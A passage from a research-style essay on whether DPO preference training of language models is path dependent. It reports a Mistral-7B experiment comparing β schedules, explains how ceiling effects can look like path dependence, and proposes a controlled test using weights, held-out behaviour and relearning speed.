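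The most direct experiment is in *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026), which used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training with a setting called β. One copy of Mistral-7B trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01. The scores below compare the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers, averaged over five runs.

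| Ability | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The two copies ended on the same setting but were not the same model. The second copy also had twice as many training steps, so separating the effect of the earlier setting from that of the extra steps would require a copy trained for 400 steps at 0.01. The tests were also small, with only three logic questions. The result suggests path dependence but doesn't prove that a higher β leaves permanent damage.

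A ceiling alone does not make the model's behaviour depend on its history in this way, because cancelling a push still returns the model to its starting point. A ceiling can, however, make opposite pushes from the baseline look unequal.

A ceiling can still look like path dependence because it hides how far training has gone. Two models might both show a trait in every sampled answer, although one has log-odds of 6 and the other 9. If opposite training subtracts 6 from each, their rates become 50% and 95%. The longer-trained model seems to have become resistant because of its history, but its current log-odds explain the whole difference.

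### A test that separates them

A suitable experiment would use a trait that the unsteered model shows about half the time, and would record log-odds for each question. A researcher would train copies of the model towards the trait for different lengths of time, then train each one back. Other copies would be trained away from the trait first and then towards it. Each stage should begin with a fresh optimiser, because the optimiser's running averages also carry information from past training.

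The experiment also needs controls, including the original model and a model that skips the first stage but is trained on the same amount of text on the same subject. The second control would address the problem with the zero-step comparison in Huang and colleagues' table. Repeating each run several times would show how much models differ by chance.

The researcher would then stop the return training where the average log-odds match the original and make three comparisons:

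1. **Weights.** Calculate how much of the first stage's weight change the second stage reversed, and compare the remaining difference with that between repeats of the same run. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so this comparison isn't enough by itself.
2. **Held-out behaviour.** Compare answers and probabilities on questions used for neither training nor matching, including questions about other traits.
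3. **Speed of relearning.** Repeat the first-stage training in small steps and record the log-odds after each one.

The third comparison can reveal differences that the second misses. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026), models whose internal features differed more from those of a properly retrained model also behaved more differently after a little further training.

| Finding | Ceiling alone | Path dependence |
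|---|---|---|
| Opposite changes from the baseline | Unequal in percentage points, equal in log-odds | May be equal or unequal on either scale |
| Held-out behaviour after training there and back | Same as the original | May differ |
| Relearning speed | Same as the controls | May differ |

Faster relearning has more than one possible cause, so the researcher should also train the matched models in the direction opposite to the first stage. If they learn faster than the controls in both directions, the earlier training has probably made them easier to change in general. If they learn faster only in the direction of the first stage, they have kept something specific to the behaviour they first learned.
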